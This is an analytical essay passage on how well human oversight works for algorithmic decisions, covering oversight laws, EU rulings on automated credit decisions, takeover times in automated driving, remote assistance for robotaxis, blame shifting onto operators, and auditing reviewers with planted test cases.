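Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise staff discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input but don't define it precisely. He argues that people can't reliably provide the protection these documents promise. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often disagree with risk scores, but frequently they do so to detain people who were recommended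 for release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

His second argument is that these rules do harm by reassuring the public and letting agencies adopt systems that should have been rejected on their merits. His example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision to allow COMPAS in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. The court approved the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if a score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's doubts about its accuracy still apply. Green thinks officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

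One reply is that the evidence isn't one-sided enough to support the argument. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that research may improve oversight. An override also isn't a mistake just because it departs from the score. A judge may know something the score omits, so calling her decision wrong requires a standard other than the score.

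It is also hard to show that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad systems. Green documents officials who defend their tools by pointing to human discretion, but some might have bought the same tools without those rules. An appeal can also matter to someone who wants a hearing, even if it does little to reduce the overall error rate. These are reasons to keep human review, but not to accept it as a substitute for testing the model. An agency that relies on review should have to show how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they add.

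### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If a bank relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

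Green points out that, read literally, the word "solely" lets an organisation escape Article 22 by adding a clerk who approves everything. European regulators have rejected that reading in their guidance. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. An agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because the lender's employee signs the refusal.

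In February 2025, the court ruled on what such a person may learn. An Austrian woman had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the explanation might show how different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The ruling gives a rejected applicant a way to learn what would have changed the outcome, but not why training produced the rule behind the decision.

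Article 14 of the AI Act, which will apply to credit scoring from December 2027, requires providers to design systems so that overseers can understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, two people generally must confirm a match separately.

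These duties cover most of what a reviewer needs, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not help much, since Green cites evidence that the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the system. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) adds that reviewers may gradually lose the skill to check the system, so hiring competent reviewers is not enough.

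### How fast can a driver take over?

Unlike driver assistance, conditionally automated driving lets the driver do something else until the car requests that she take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these requests and defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. In one collection of 520 cases, mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. The average from four manufacturers' data was 1.14 seconds, so the conditions make a large difference.

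Averages also hide how slow some drivers are. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, drivers took 3.98 seconds on average, but the slowest took 16.3. Drivers don't regain control as soon as they react, either. Participants in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 to regain control.

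At 45 mph (20.1 m/s), a car travels 55 metres in the 2.72 seconds before the driver brakes. Braking at a constant 7 m/s² takes another 29 metres, so the takeover request must come at least 4.2 seconds before the collision point. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact in Tempe and about 1.65 seconds before in Key Largo. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests on real cars in which two vehicles gave warnings only about half a second before leaving the lane. Few drivers could respond to such warnings in time, so their safety depends on noticing the problem before the warning comes.

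Drivers find it hard to stay attentive when the car rarely needs their help. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, and MIT's AgeLab studied 29 volunteers who drove a Volvo with its assistance system for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that one group was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system. In a second study, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month. According to the trade site Electronics360, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings in just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot, or about one every three miles. Many learned the timing of the reminders, so they could satisfy the monitor by touching the wheel, whether or not they were watching the road.

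The share of time people spend inattentive does not always grow with practice. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time in each of five drives, but individual glances tended to get longer, and one long glance is more dangerous than several short ones.

Drivers who do step in look better in recordings from ordinary roads. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and analysed 6,206 in detail. In 65.6% of those with braking or steering, the driver acted before the assistance switched off. They also reviewed 323 cases in which a car was rapidly approaching the vehicle ahead. In about 30% of these, the recorded signals omitted a vehicle visible in the video, showed it late or showed it inconsistently.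 The driver may have corrected an error that the system gave no sign of, though the recordings don't identify its cause.

Taking over didn't end the danger immediately. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if both vehicles keep their current speeds. In 78.5% of 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. The conflict took a median of about 2.1 seconds to resolve. The dataset contains only takeovers, so it can't show how often drivers failed to intervene. Drivers can also make things worse by overriding a system, as one did in Texas by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

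### Remote help for driverless cars

Operators of driverless taxis employ people who can help the cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of these agents on duty worldwide at about 70 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer requests from the software rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but that Waymo says they have done so only in training.

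This arrangement works only when the software detects a difficulty, because if it misreads a scene with high confidence, it sends no request for help. After the Waymo hit the child in Santa Monica, a remote agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The NTSB's preliminary account mentions no remote help before the impact.

In the Austin school bus incident of January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to the NTSB. Its software then sent a request for help to an agent in Michigan, who gave the wrong answer. The agent overturned a correct decision, as the reviewer did in 38 cases.

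*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, draws on letters from seven companies, all of which claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin incident is good evidence that this safeguard can fail. The senator's office also asks whether the agent involved had an American driving licence, because about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local one. That is a reasonable question about the workforce, but licensing may not explain this error, since the agent was in Michigan.

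The companies reported average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard limits them. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 35 mph, a car travels about 8 metres during a half-second round trip. This delay matters a lot when an operator is driving the car remotely, which Tesla allows at up to 10 mph, but much less when an operator is answering a question about a stationary scene.

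None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars get remote help. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and agents answer one request in a thousand wrongly. With a request every 100 miles, agents would give 40 wrong answers a week, but with one every 10,000 miles, they would give one wrong answer every two or three weeks. An auditor can't estimate this risk without knowing the number of requests. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the safety of the car and its remote assistant should be judged together. Fleet crash rates already reflect both, but they can't show how safety would change if the company halved its remote staff.

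Streetsblog USA's opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) proposes that regulators should know what each helper can authorise, how companies log those actions and how quickly they can withdraw that power. California's legislature sent the governor a bill, SB 1246, that would require remote drivers to work in the United States and hold an American licence, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese. Waymo says its agents do not drive, so the bill's effect on them would depend on how the law defines a remote driver.

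### Who takes the blame?

A person in the loop can also end up taking the blame for the system's failures. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents and their media coverage. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a system she had limited control over, protecting the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A column in The Observer applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the Uber employee in Tempe.

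The Tempe employee later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber. She could have watched the road and braked, so she bears some of the blame, but Uber does too because it had barely supervised her. Elish's idea is most useful as a warning to investigators not to stop once they have found a careless operator.

Green describes a clearer case, in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Officers who have to check such a system are responsible for how they check it, but not for the decision to buy it.

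### When a reviewer's reasons help an audit

An organisation could record why its staff agreed or disagreed with a model. If a reviewer writes only "reviewed, agree with score", an auditor learns almost nothing. The note is more useful if it cites evidence that the model didn't have and the auditor can check, such as a letter confirming the applicant's transfer. The record is more useful still if the reviewer wrote down her own decision before she saw the model's recommendation, because the auditor can then tell whether it changed her mind.

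People can also give sincere but false reasons for what they did. Green cites evidence that judges and others respond to automated advice without realising it. An auditor should therefore check people's written reasons against their decisions, just as she would check a driving model's written reasons against its driving. If a loan officer says she refuses applicants for unstable income, then among applicants with the same score, she should refuse those with less stable incomes more often.

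Outcomes provide another check, but only when a reviewer approves a loan the model refused, because the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repaid. If she refuses an applicant the model approved, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid, just as it never learned this about the applicants its old loan officers rejected.

Planted cases avoid this gap. The bank can mix test files into the reviewers' normal work, 100 with recommendations known to be wrong and others with recommendations known to be right, and keep the results from reaching real customers. If reviewers catch 60 of the 100 errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The other files show how often they overturn correct recommendations. Putting both rates into the formula above shows whether the reviewers are reducing errors or adding to them.
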